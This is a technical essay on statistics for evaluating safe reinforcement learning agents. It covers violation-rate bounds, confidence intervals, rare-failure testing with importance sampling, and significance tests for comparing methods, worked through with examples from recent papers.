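Suppose researchers train ten agents with a cost budget of 25. Nine of the final policies have an expected cost of 15 and one has an expected cost of 100. The mean is

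$$\frac{9 \times 15 + 100}{10} = 23.5,$$

which is below 25, although one policy costs four times as much as the budget allows. A paper that reported only this mean could describe the method as safe. The median of 15 would look even better.

The budget limits the expected cost of each policy, not the mean over ten policies. Nobody who uses the unsafe policy benefits from the other nine being cautious. A 95% confidence interval for the mean, calculated with the t-distribution, would run from about 4 to 43. Readers could see from this interval that the mean might be over the budget, but not that one run already was.

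Ray and colleagues avoid this cancellation by averaging each run's excess over the budget, and the same can be done for the checkpoints of a single run. Here, the unsafe run exceeds the budget by 75 and the others don't exceed it, so the average excess is 7.5. The average would also be 7.5 if all ten runs had a cost of 32.5, so it helps to state how many runs exceeded the budget as well.

### Unpredictable costs within a policy

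Even a policy that meets its budget exactly can have very different costs from one episode to the next. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between going left and right. Going left earns 1 point and causes 1 unit of damage, after which the agent chooses again. Going right ends the episode.

If the *expected* damage must not exceed $c$, the best policy in their experiment goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ each time. The probability of exactly $k$ units of damage is then

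$$P(D = k) = \frac{1}{1+c}\left(\frac{c}{1+c}\right)^{k} .$$

With a limit of 5, the agent goes left five times out of six. The average damage per episode is exactly 5, but the standard deviation is about 5.5. About 17% of episodes have no damage, 33% have more than 5 units, and 2.6% have 20 or more. In a test of 1,000 episodes, the worst would typically have around 40 units.

Castellano and colleagues compare this with a rule that damage must not exceed 5 in any episode. The best policy under this rule goes left five times and then right, so it always incurs exactly 5 units of damage. Both policies have the same expected return and expected damage, so they would look identical in a table of averages.

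The steadier policy must depend on how much damage the agent has already done. An agent that observes only its current position can't tell when the damage has reached five, so it can keep the stricter rule only by going right immediately and earning nothing. Castellano and colleagues solve this by including the remaining damage budget in the state. The steadier policy would also satisfy the limit on expected damage, so that limit doesn't require the damage to vary, but it doesn't discourage variation either.

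For a policy like this, researchers could report the share of episodes above the limit alongside the average. Here that share is 33% for the random policy and 0% for the policy that counts.

### What zero violations prove

Suppose a policy gets through 1,000 evaluation episodes without a violation. Its true violation rate could still be above zero. If it violates the specification in a share $p$ of episodes, the probability that $n$ independent episodes are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

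$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

For 1,000 episodes without a violation, the bound is about 0.3%. A policy with a higher violation rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test. A policy with a rate of 0.1% would pass it 37% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent and resemble the conditions the agent will face in use. If the environment has no randomness, every episode starts in the same place, and the agent follows its greedy policy, then all 1,000 episodes are identical and provide no more information than one. Safety Gym avoids this by rearranging the objects at the start of every episode. In the gridworlds of *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, the slippery floor provides the randomness.

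The bound of 0.3% applies only to the policy that the researchers tested. If they want to know how often the training procedure produces an unsafe policy, they have to count runs. With 30 clean runs, the formula gives

$$1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\% .$$

Up to about 9.5% of training runs could therefore produce an unsafe policy, however many episodes the researchers use to test each policy. Longer tests are more likely to reveal that a policy is unsafe. With short tests, even some of the 30 "clean" policies may be unsafe.

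Pooling the episodes can give an upper bound on the violation rate that is far too low. Thirty runs with 1,000 clean episodes each make 30,000 clean episodes, for an apparent upper bound of 0.01%. But suppose 5% of training runs produce a policy that falls in a tenth of its episodes. The average rate over all possible runs is then 0.5%, 50 times the apparent bound. There is still a 21% chance that none of the 30 runs is bad, in which case all 30,000 episodes will probably be clean.

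The same problem affects the test by Yun and colleagues. Some methods were safe in all 10,000 of their final drone episodes, but those episodes came from only ten training runs per method. By themselves, ten safe runs only rule out a share of unsafe runs above about 26%, so a stronger claim about the training procedure needs a proof. An experiment alone would need 299 safe runs to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs produce an unsafe policy.

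### Intervals when there are violations

If there are some violations, researchers can calculate an exact binomial interval, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson introduced in 1934. Suppose $k$ of $n$ independent episodes contain a violation. The lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which $k$ or more such episodes would have a probability of only 2.5%, and the upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would:

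$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p_L^{\,j} (1-p_L)^{n-j} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p_U^{\,j} (1-p_U)^{n-j} = 0.025 .$$

When $k$ is 0, the lower limit is 0. The same formulas work for runs if $k$ is the number of runs that produced an unsafe policy.

| Number observed | 95% interval for 1,000 episodes of one policy | 95% interval for 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0.37% | 0% to 11.6% |
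| 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% | 0.1% to 17.2% |
| 2 | 0.02% to 0.72% | 0.8% to 22.1% |
| 5 | 0.16% to 1.16% | 5.6% to 34.7% |
| 10 | 0.48% to 1.83% | 17.3% to 52.8% |

The upper limits for zero observed violations are slightly higher than the earlier bounds of 0.3% and 9.5% because this interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side instead of 5% on one side. The interval's true coverage is at least 95% and often higher, so it can be a little wider than necessary.

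The intervals are wide when violations are rare. In Yun and colleagues' drone test, the worst policy of the ordinary learning algorithm broke the ceiling rule in two of its 1,000 episodes. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 140. This range also doesn't account for the policy being the worst of ten, so its observed rate is probably too high.

The interval requires each trial to have a yes-or-no outcome. If a robot can touch several vases in one episode, the researcher should count the episodes with at least one touch, not the total number of touches. Touches in the same episode are not independent, because a robot that gets stuck against a vase will touch it on the next step too.

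### Finding rare failures faster

Ordinary testing becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million episodes without a failure. If each episode lasts a minute on a physical robot, the testing takes almost six years of continuous operation.

Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found a more efficient way to search for failures. An agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes provides almost no failures to learn from, but earlier versions of the same agent failed much more often. The researchers used episodes from these earlier versions to train a neural network to predict which starting situations lead to failure. They then tested the final agent in the situations the network rated most dangerous.

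They tried this with a simulated humanoid robot and a simulated car, and measured how many episodes it typically took to find one failure:

| Task | Random testing | Testing guided by the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |

These are medians. If the humanoid has the same chance of failure in every random episode, a median of 110,000 episodes implies a failure rate of about 1 in 160,000. A test of 1,000 random episodes would then have a 99.4% chance of finding no failures. Uesato and colleagues report that random testing could miss failures even when it used as much computing power as training.

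The method assumes that the final agent fails in situations similar to those where the weaker agents had trouble. This is plausible if a sharp bend is difficult for every version of a driving agent. It would not hold if the final agent had mastered sharp bends but learned to drive so fast that it crashed on gentle ones. Testers relying on the predictor would then test the wrong situations.

Deliberately choosing dangerous situations makes failures look too common, but researchers can correct for this. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in ordinary use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. If $F_i$ is 1 when episode $i$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the corrected estimate is

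$$\hat{p}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F_i .$$

This is called *importance sampling*. Suppose 1% of ordinary situations are dangerous, and the agent fails in 10% of those but never in the others. The true failure rate is 0.1%. In 1,000 random episodes, the researcher would expect one failure and have a 37% chance of seeing none. If half of the test episodes start in dangerous situations instead, there will be about 50 failures. Each counts as $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ of a failure, so the estimate is $50 \times 0.02 / 1000 = 0.1\%$, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is about 0.014 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for random testing. Random testing would need more than 50,000 episodes to be as accurate.

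The estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is poor, as long as every situation that can lead to failure has some chance of appearing in the test. If the predictor excludes a class of failures from the test, the estimate will leave them out. If it gives them only a tiny chance of appearing, the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

DeepMind (2019) described this work alongside another approach that directly searches for situations in which an agent earns the least reward. It reported that the new methods could find, within minutes, failures that would otherwise have taken days to find or gone unnoticed. The search sometimes also revealed kinds of behaviour not seen in random tests. For example, *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* describes a search for mazes that were difficult for agents that navigated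 as well as humans on average. The search found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to real cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres around a self-driving car on a test track, then corrected the crash rate for how rare such manoeuvres are in normal traffic. They estimated that this method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. The correction depends on an accurate model of normal traffic. If the model makes sudden braking ten times too rare, crashes caused by sudden braking will count for a tenth of what they should.

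## Comparing two methods

Most safe reinforcement learning papers measure return and violations to show that a new method is better than an old one. A plot with a line and a shaded band for each method doesn't show how uncertain the difference between them is. Comparing safety as well as return is harder because the method with the higher return often has more violations.

### An interval for the difference

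Suppose method A has an average return of 80 and method B has an average return of 70, and the standard deviation between runs is 12 for both. With $n$ runs per method, the difference divided by its standard error is

$$t = \frac{80-70}{\sqrt{12^2/n + 12^2/n}} .$$

The *p-value* is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the two methods were equally good. It is not the probability that they are equally good.

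| Runs per method | $t$ | p-value | 95% interval for the difference | Expected width of each range band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.22 | −7.5 to 27.5 | 28 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.08 | −1.3 to 21.3 | 37 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 0.01 | 2.3 to 17.7 | 45 |
| 30 | 3.2 | 0.002 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 49 |

Increasing the number of runs from ten to 30 turns weak evidence into strong evidence, but it also widens both minimum-to-maximum bands. If the bands are centred on the means, they overlap by about 27 points with ten runs and 39 points with 30. Anyone who judged by the overlap would become less confident as the evidence improved.

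Confidence intervals for the two means do shrink with more runs, but comparing them by eye is still unreliable. With 20 runs per method, the intervals would be 80 ± 5.6 and 70 ± 5.6, which overlap slightly even though the p-value is 0.01. Two intervals of equal width separate only when the difference between the means is about 1.4 times as large as a test would require. Bars of one standard error mislead in the opposite direction, because they can separate even when a test would find no significant difference. With ten runs per method, two bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.17.

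### Welch's test

The usual test for a difference between two means is Welch's t-test, which allows the methods to have different standard deviations:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}, \qquad \nu \approx \frac{\left(s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_1^2/n_1)^2}{n_1-1} + \dfrac{(s_2^2/n_2)^2}{n_2-1}} .$$

Here $\bar{x}$, $s$ and $n$ are each method's mean, standard deviation and number of runs. The degrees of freedom $\nu$ determine how large $t$ must be to count as significant.

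The older Student's test assumes equal standard deviations, so its p-value can be far too small when the method with fewer runs varies much more. Suppose a baseline has five runs with a standard deviation of 20, a new method has 20 runs with a standard deviation of 4, and their means differ by 10. Student's test gives a p-value of 0.04 and Welch's gives 0.33. Student's test pools the two standard deviations, so the new method's 20 consistent runs cause it to underestimate the uncertainty in the baseline's mean.

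Even a correct test can give a false positive. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two groups of five runs on HalfCheetah, both using the same code. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564. Both results suggest a real difference, although there was none.

To find out how often this happens, they repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm into two random groups and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, they found a difference about 10% of the time using the bootstrap and slightly more than 5% of the time using Welch's test. They recommend Welch's test over the bootstrap and advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. Patterson and colleagues prefer the bootstrap as a default, but Welch's test seems the better choice for the five or ten runs typical of safe reinforcement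 learning.

### How many runs to plan for

A test can also miss a real difference. If method A really is 10 points better and the standard deviation is 12, Welch's test at the 5% level detects the difference in about 42% of experiments with ten runs per method and 89% with 30. This probability is the test's *power*. To detect a true difference of $\epsilon$ with 80% power, each method needs roughly

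$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. For a difference of 10 points, that is about 23 runs per method. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes four times as many.

Colas and colleagues demonstrate the calculation with two versions of a learning algorithm, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that explores by adding it to its network's weights. Five runs of each gave average returns of 3,523 and 4,905, with a p-value of 0.1. They calculated that a test with five runs per version had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of this size, compared with 19% for ten runs. When they used ten runs, the test detected a difference.

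Those percentages match a one-sided test, which can detect an advantage only in a direction chosen beforehand. For the more common two-sided test, the same calculation gives about 68% and 31%.

The calculation needs an estimate of $\sigma$, and a small pilot study estimates it poorly. An estimate from five runs can easily be 40% too low. In an example from Colas and colleagues, an error of that size makes seven runs look sufficient when the experiment needs 17. They therefore recommend a pilot study of at least 20 runs, which is more than many safe reinforcement learning papers use for their main results.

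Researchers should also fix the number of runs in advance. If they test after ten runs per method, add ten more only when the difference is not significant, and test again, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 8%.

### Matching the seeds

Researchers often train both methods with the same list of seeds and compare the runs in pairs. If the standard deviations are equal and $\rho$ is the correlation between paired results, the standard deviation of the differences is

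$$s_d = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)} .$$

A paired test divides the average difference by $s_d/\sqrt{n}$. In the ten-run example, a correlation of 0.5 between paired runs would lower the p-value from 0.08 to about 0.03. With no correlation, pairing would raise it to about 0.095, because a paired test has fewer degrees of freedom.

Matching runs by seed helps when the seed fixes something that affects both methods throughout training, such as the layout of a maze. It helps much less when the seed fixes only the starting weights. Bjorck and colleagues found hardly any correlation even between two runs of the same algorithm with the same starting weights. The two methods also soon choose different actions, and the same random numbers then no longer produce the same events.

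A driving experiment shows that matching does not always help. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars with PPO-Lagrangian. Their new method adds a reward bonus based on CLIP, a pretrained model that scores how well an image fits a description. They measured the *catastrophe rate*, the share of episodes with a cost above 100, which is four times the budget of 25.

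On the hardest setting of the MetaDrive simulator, with ten seeds per method, the catastrophe rate was 31.6% for the baseline and 19.4% for the new method. Welch's test on the published rates for each run gives a p-value of about 0.03, while a paired test gives about 0.06. Pairing made the test weaker because the correlation between matched runs was about −0.3. The new method had the lower rate in nine of the ten pairs, but in the tenth its rate was 26 percentage points higher. Researchers should choose the test before seeing the results, or they will be tempted to report the smaller p-value.

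Tetteh and Fleming had a second batch of five runs of the new method with the same effective settings. Its catastrophe rate was 27.6%, only 4 points below the baseline. The 95% interval for the original reduction was 3.2 to 21.8 points, which includes an effect that small.

On the easiest setting, with three seeds per method, the catastrophe rate rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. A bootstrap interval put the increase between 5.3 and 35.3 points, but bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow. A permutation test is more conservative. If the methods were equally good, every way of dividing the six results into two groups of three would be equally likely. There are only 20 ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.05 for a one-sided test or 0.10 for a two-sided one. With four runs per method there are 70 ways, and the lowest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.03.

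### A near tie on SafetyCarReach

Tetteh and Fleming also tested their method on SafetyCarReach, where a simulated car must reach a goal while avoiding eight puddles and a moving box. They trained each method with three seeds for one million steps and again for two million. They then tested all 12 final policies on 200 episodes each, with deterministic actions. The table shows the catastrophe rates.

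| Training steps | Seed | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 42 | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 million | 123 | 14.0% | 12.0% |
| 1 million | 456 | 16.0% | 15.5% |
| 2 million | 42 | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| 2 million | 123 | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 million | 456 | 14.5% | 8.5% |
| **Pooled** | | **13.2%** | **12.7%** |

The new method did better in four of the six pairs. With seeds 42 and 123, the method that did better at one million steps did worse at two million. The 95% interval for the change in the catastrophe rate runs from a reduction of 3.1 points to an increase of 1.9 points, so Tetteh and Fleming report no detectable improvement.

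Much of the disagreement between pairs may come from the tests being short. If a policy has a true catastrophe rate of 13%, its measured rate over 200 episodes has a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. The six baseline runs had a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, so they might all have been equally safe. For this comparison, longer tests could help as much as more training runs. On the hardest MetaDrive setting, the baseline runs varied about twice as much as expected from 50-episode tests alone, so more training runs are essential there.

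Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the methods are equally safe. To support that claim, researchers can decide in advance how large an increase in the catastrophe rate would be acceptable, then check whether the interval excludes any larger increase. If they had chosen 2 points here, the upper limit of 1.9 would just have met that standard, though an interval from six runs per method is probably too narrow.

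The new method's advantage over the baseline was much smaller in the tests, which used deterministic actions, than in training, which used random ones. After two million steps, the average cost in recent training episodes was 25.6 for the new method and 43.0 for the baseline. In tests of the same policies, the average costs were about 32 and 34, respectively.

### Testing at every checkpoint

Learning curves tempt researchers to look for the point where two methods are furthest apart. Suppose two equally good methods have 30 checkpoints each, and a researcher tests for a difference at every one with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the results at different checkpoints were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

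$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\% .$$

Neighbouring checkpoints of the same run tend to have similar results, so the real figure lies somewhere between 5% and 79%.

For multiple comparisons, Colas and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 30 checkpoints, a difference must have a p-value below 0.0017 to be significant. The difference between 80 and 70 with 30 runs per method had a p-value of 0.002, so it would narrowly fail.

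Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the checkpoints are correlated. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young describe an alternative in *Resampling-Based Multiple Testing* (1993). Applied to learning curves, it randomly shuffles whole runs between the two methods thousands of times and records the largest $t$ at any checkpoint each time. The largest $t$ from the unshuffled data is significant if it exceeds 95% of the recorded values.

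A simpler approach is to choose one checkpoint beforehand, or to reduce each run to a single number, such as its average return over the last ten checkpoints, so that one test is enough.

These corrections don't fix the selection bias from reporting each method's best checkpoint. In the earlier example with 30 equally good checkpoints and ten episodes per test, the best score was about 39 points too high. For an equally good method whose returns vary a third as much between episodes, the best score would be 13 points too high, so the more variable method would seem 26 points better. Unless researchers retest the selected policies, more training runs only make this false difference look more certain.

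### Ranking by return and cost

In the CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues compared methods on both return and cost. The winner on a task was the method with the highest return among those with an average cost below 25. They applied this rule to 24 combinations of eight tasks and three difficulty levels.

| Method | Wins | Combinations within the cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 17 of 24 |
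| FOCOPS | 6 | 20 of 24 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 23 of 24 |

P3O, which raises a penalty when the agent violates its limit, had the most wins but exceeded the limit in seven combinations. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit most reliably but rarely had the highest return. Someone who can test several methods on their own task and keep the best safe one might start with P3O, but they would have more reason to choose PPO-Lagrangian if they couldn't test first.

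The rule prevents a method from making up for excessive cost with a high return. However, a method with an average cost of 24.9 passes, while one with 25.1 fails. Lagrangian methods adjust their penalty to bring the cost close to the budget, so their average costs are especially likely to fall near 25. A method whose true average cost is exactly 25 will pass about half the time. Requiring the upper end of the cost's confidence interval to be below 25 would make a method that exceeds the budget less likely to pass by chance, but would also disqualify some methods that meet it.

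The rule also uses averages over runs, so a method's unsafe runs can raise its average return while its safe runs lower its average cost. Suppose half of method A's runs have a return of 100 and a cost of 35, and the other half have a return of 60 and a cost of 5. Its average return is 80 and its average cost is 20. Method B has a return of 75 and a cost of 20 in every run. Method A wins under the rule, although each of its runs either exceeds the budget or has a lower return than method B.

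A scatter plot makes it clear that the same runs had both the highest returns and the highest costs. Each run is a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis, and a vertical line marks the budget. Method A's runs form two separate clusters, one of them over the budget. Separate bar charts of return and cost would not show which returns and costs came from the same run.

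If a researcher will claim success when a method is better on either return or cost, testing each at the 5% level can raise the false-alarm rate to nearly 10%. If the claim requires the method to be better on both, each test can use the 5% level without a correction, because both results must be significant.

### When neither method wins on both

Suppose method A has a return of 80 and a cost of 16, and method B has a return of 90 and a cost of 21. Both meet a budget of 25, so B ranks higher under the CRAX rule, but only A meets a budget of 20. Regardless of the budget, B earns 10 more points of return and incurs 5 more units of cost. Without a fixed budget, B is preferable only to someone who would accept an extra unit of cost for 2 points of return.

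Training each method with several budgets gives a fuller comparison. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced the return by much more than raising it to 35 increased it. If two methods respond differently to tighter budgets, the method that performs better at 25 may be the worse of the two at 15.

Violations during training can matter as a third outcome. On the easiest level, Tomilin and colleagues compared how far four of the methods exceeded the budget during training. P3O exceeded it furthest on most tasks. On one task, where a humanoid robot has to stay below a speed limit, P3O's average excess was larger than the budget, yet its final policy met the limit.

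Daneshmand and colleagues combine learning and safety in a single measure, *falls-to-success*, which is the number of times a robot falls in training before its return reaches a threshold and stays there. A method can't do well by keeping the robot still, because the return also has to reach the threshold. But some runs never reach it, and averaging only the successful runs can favour an unreliable method. If one method succeeds in two runs out of ten after 50 falls each, and another succeeds in all ten after 100 falls each, the first has the better average. They therefore report the number of successful runs next to each average. They also use seven thresholds per robot, so readers can check whether the ranking depends on the threshold.

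An agent can also have a low cost because it hardly does its task. In Tetteh and Fleming's hardest MetaDrive setting, 28.6% of the new method's episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for the baseline. Part of the drop in the catastrophe rate may therefore come from cars that did very little. On the FormulaOne racing task, none of their policies completed the first of seven stages in 1,000 evaluation episodes. The methods with the lowest costs were mostly those whose cars travelled the shortest distances, so Tetteh and Fleming did not interpret the lower costs as better safety.

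Returns are comparable only if both methods are scored with the same reward. On SafetyCarReach, the training return after two million steps was 23.7 for the new method and 0.9 for the baseline, but the new method's figure included its CLIP bonus, which could be as high as about 31 points per episode.

### Tuning and the choice of baseline

More runs make it easier to tell two particular sets of settings apart, but they don't show that either method had good settings. Tomilin and colleagues found an example on Point Push, a task where a simulated robot pushes a block to a goal while avoiding hazards. FOCOPS originally had the highest return among the safe reinforcement learning methods. PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O had returns between 25 and 34.

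All three use PPO's *clip* setting, which limits how much the policy gains from changing an action's probability in one update. At a setting of 0.3, changing the probability by more than 30% in either direction brings no further gain. Lowering the setting to 0.1 raised the returns of all three methods to about 81, above that of FOCOPS. A test of the original results could have shown with great confidence that FOCOPS was better, but only at the 0.3 setting.

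Cost was less sensitive to tuning. For PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS, it stayed close to the limit with most of the settings Tomilin and colleagues tried. Return depended much more on general learning settings, such as the clip, than on safety settings. Tuning only the safety settings of each method could therefore lead to the wrong ranking on return.

Researchers can make the comparison fairer by giving every method the same number of tuning trials and then using new seeds for the final runs. Equal tuning still favours methods that are easy to tune, but ease of tuning is also an advantage in practice.

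A poorly matched baseline can have the same effect. On FormulaOne, Tetteh and Fleming's new method had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%. It looked much safer than one version of PPO-Lagrangian, which had a rate of 18.3%, but less safe than another version, which had settings closer to its own and a rate of 2.5%. Tetteh and Fleming had only two runs of the closely matched version, so they drew no conclusion about safety from either comparison.

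### What recent papers report

The table shows how four papers from 2026 present their main results. These papers are a small selection, not a survey. "Not stated" means the main text doesn't specify whether the test used random or deterministic actions.

| Paper | Runs per method | Evaluation mode | Checkpoint reported | Band or interval | Violation measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomilin and colleagues | 10 | 128 test episodes; actions not stated | Final policy | 95% confidence interval for the mean | Average cost per episode |
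| Yun and colleagues | 10 | 1,000 test episodes with safety filters on; actions not stated | One selected checkpoint per run | 95% confidence interval for the interquartile mean | Share of episodes without a violation; largest violation |
| Daneshmand and colleagues | 10 | Training episodes with random actions and the recovery controller on | Last 10% of training for return, whole run for falls | Standard deviation in tables, 95% bootstrap interval for the interquartile mean in plots of falls-to-success | Total falls in training |
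| Tetteh and Fleming | 2 to 10 | 50 or 200 test episodes with deterministic actions | Final policy | One standard deviation in learning curves, 95% bootstrap interval for differences | Share of episodes above the budget and above four times the budget |

Each of these papers uses a different main measure of violations, so their results can't be combined into one ranking. A method with few falls in Daneshmand and colleagues' training runs might still exceed a cost budget in a separate test.

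The number of runs also varies more than the table shows, from five in Könighofer et al. (2025) to 100 in Brorholt et al. (2026).
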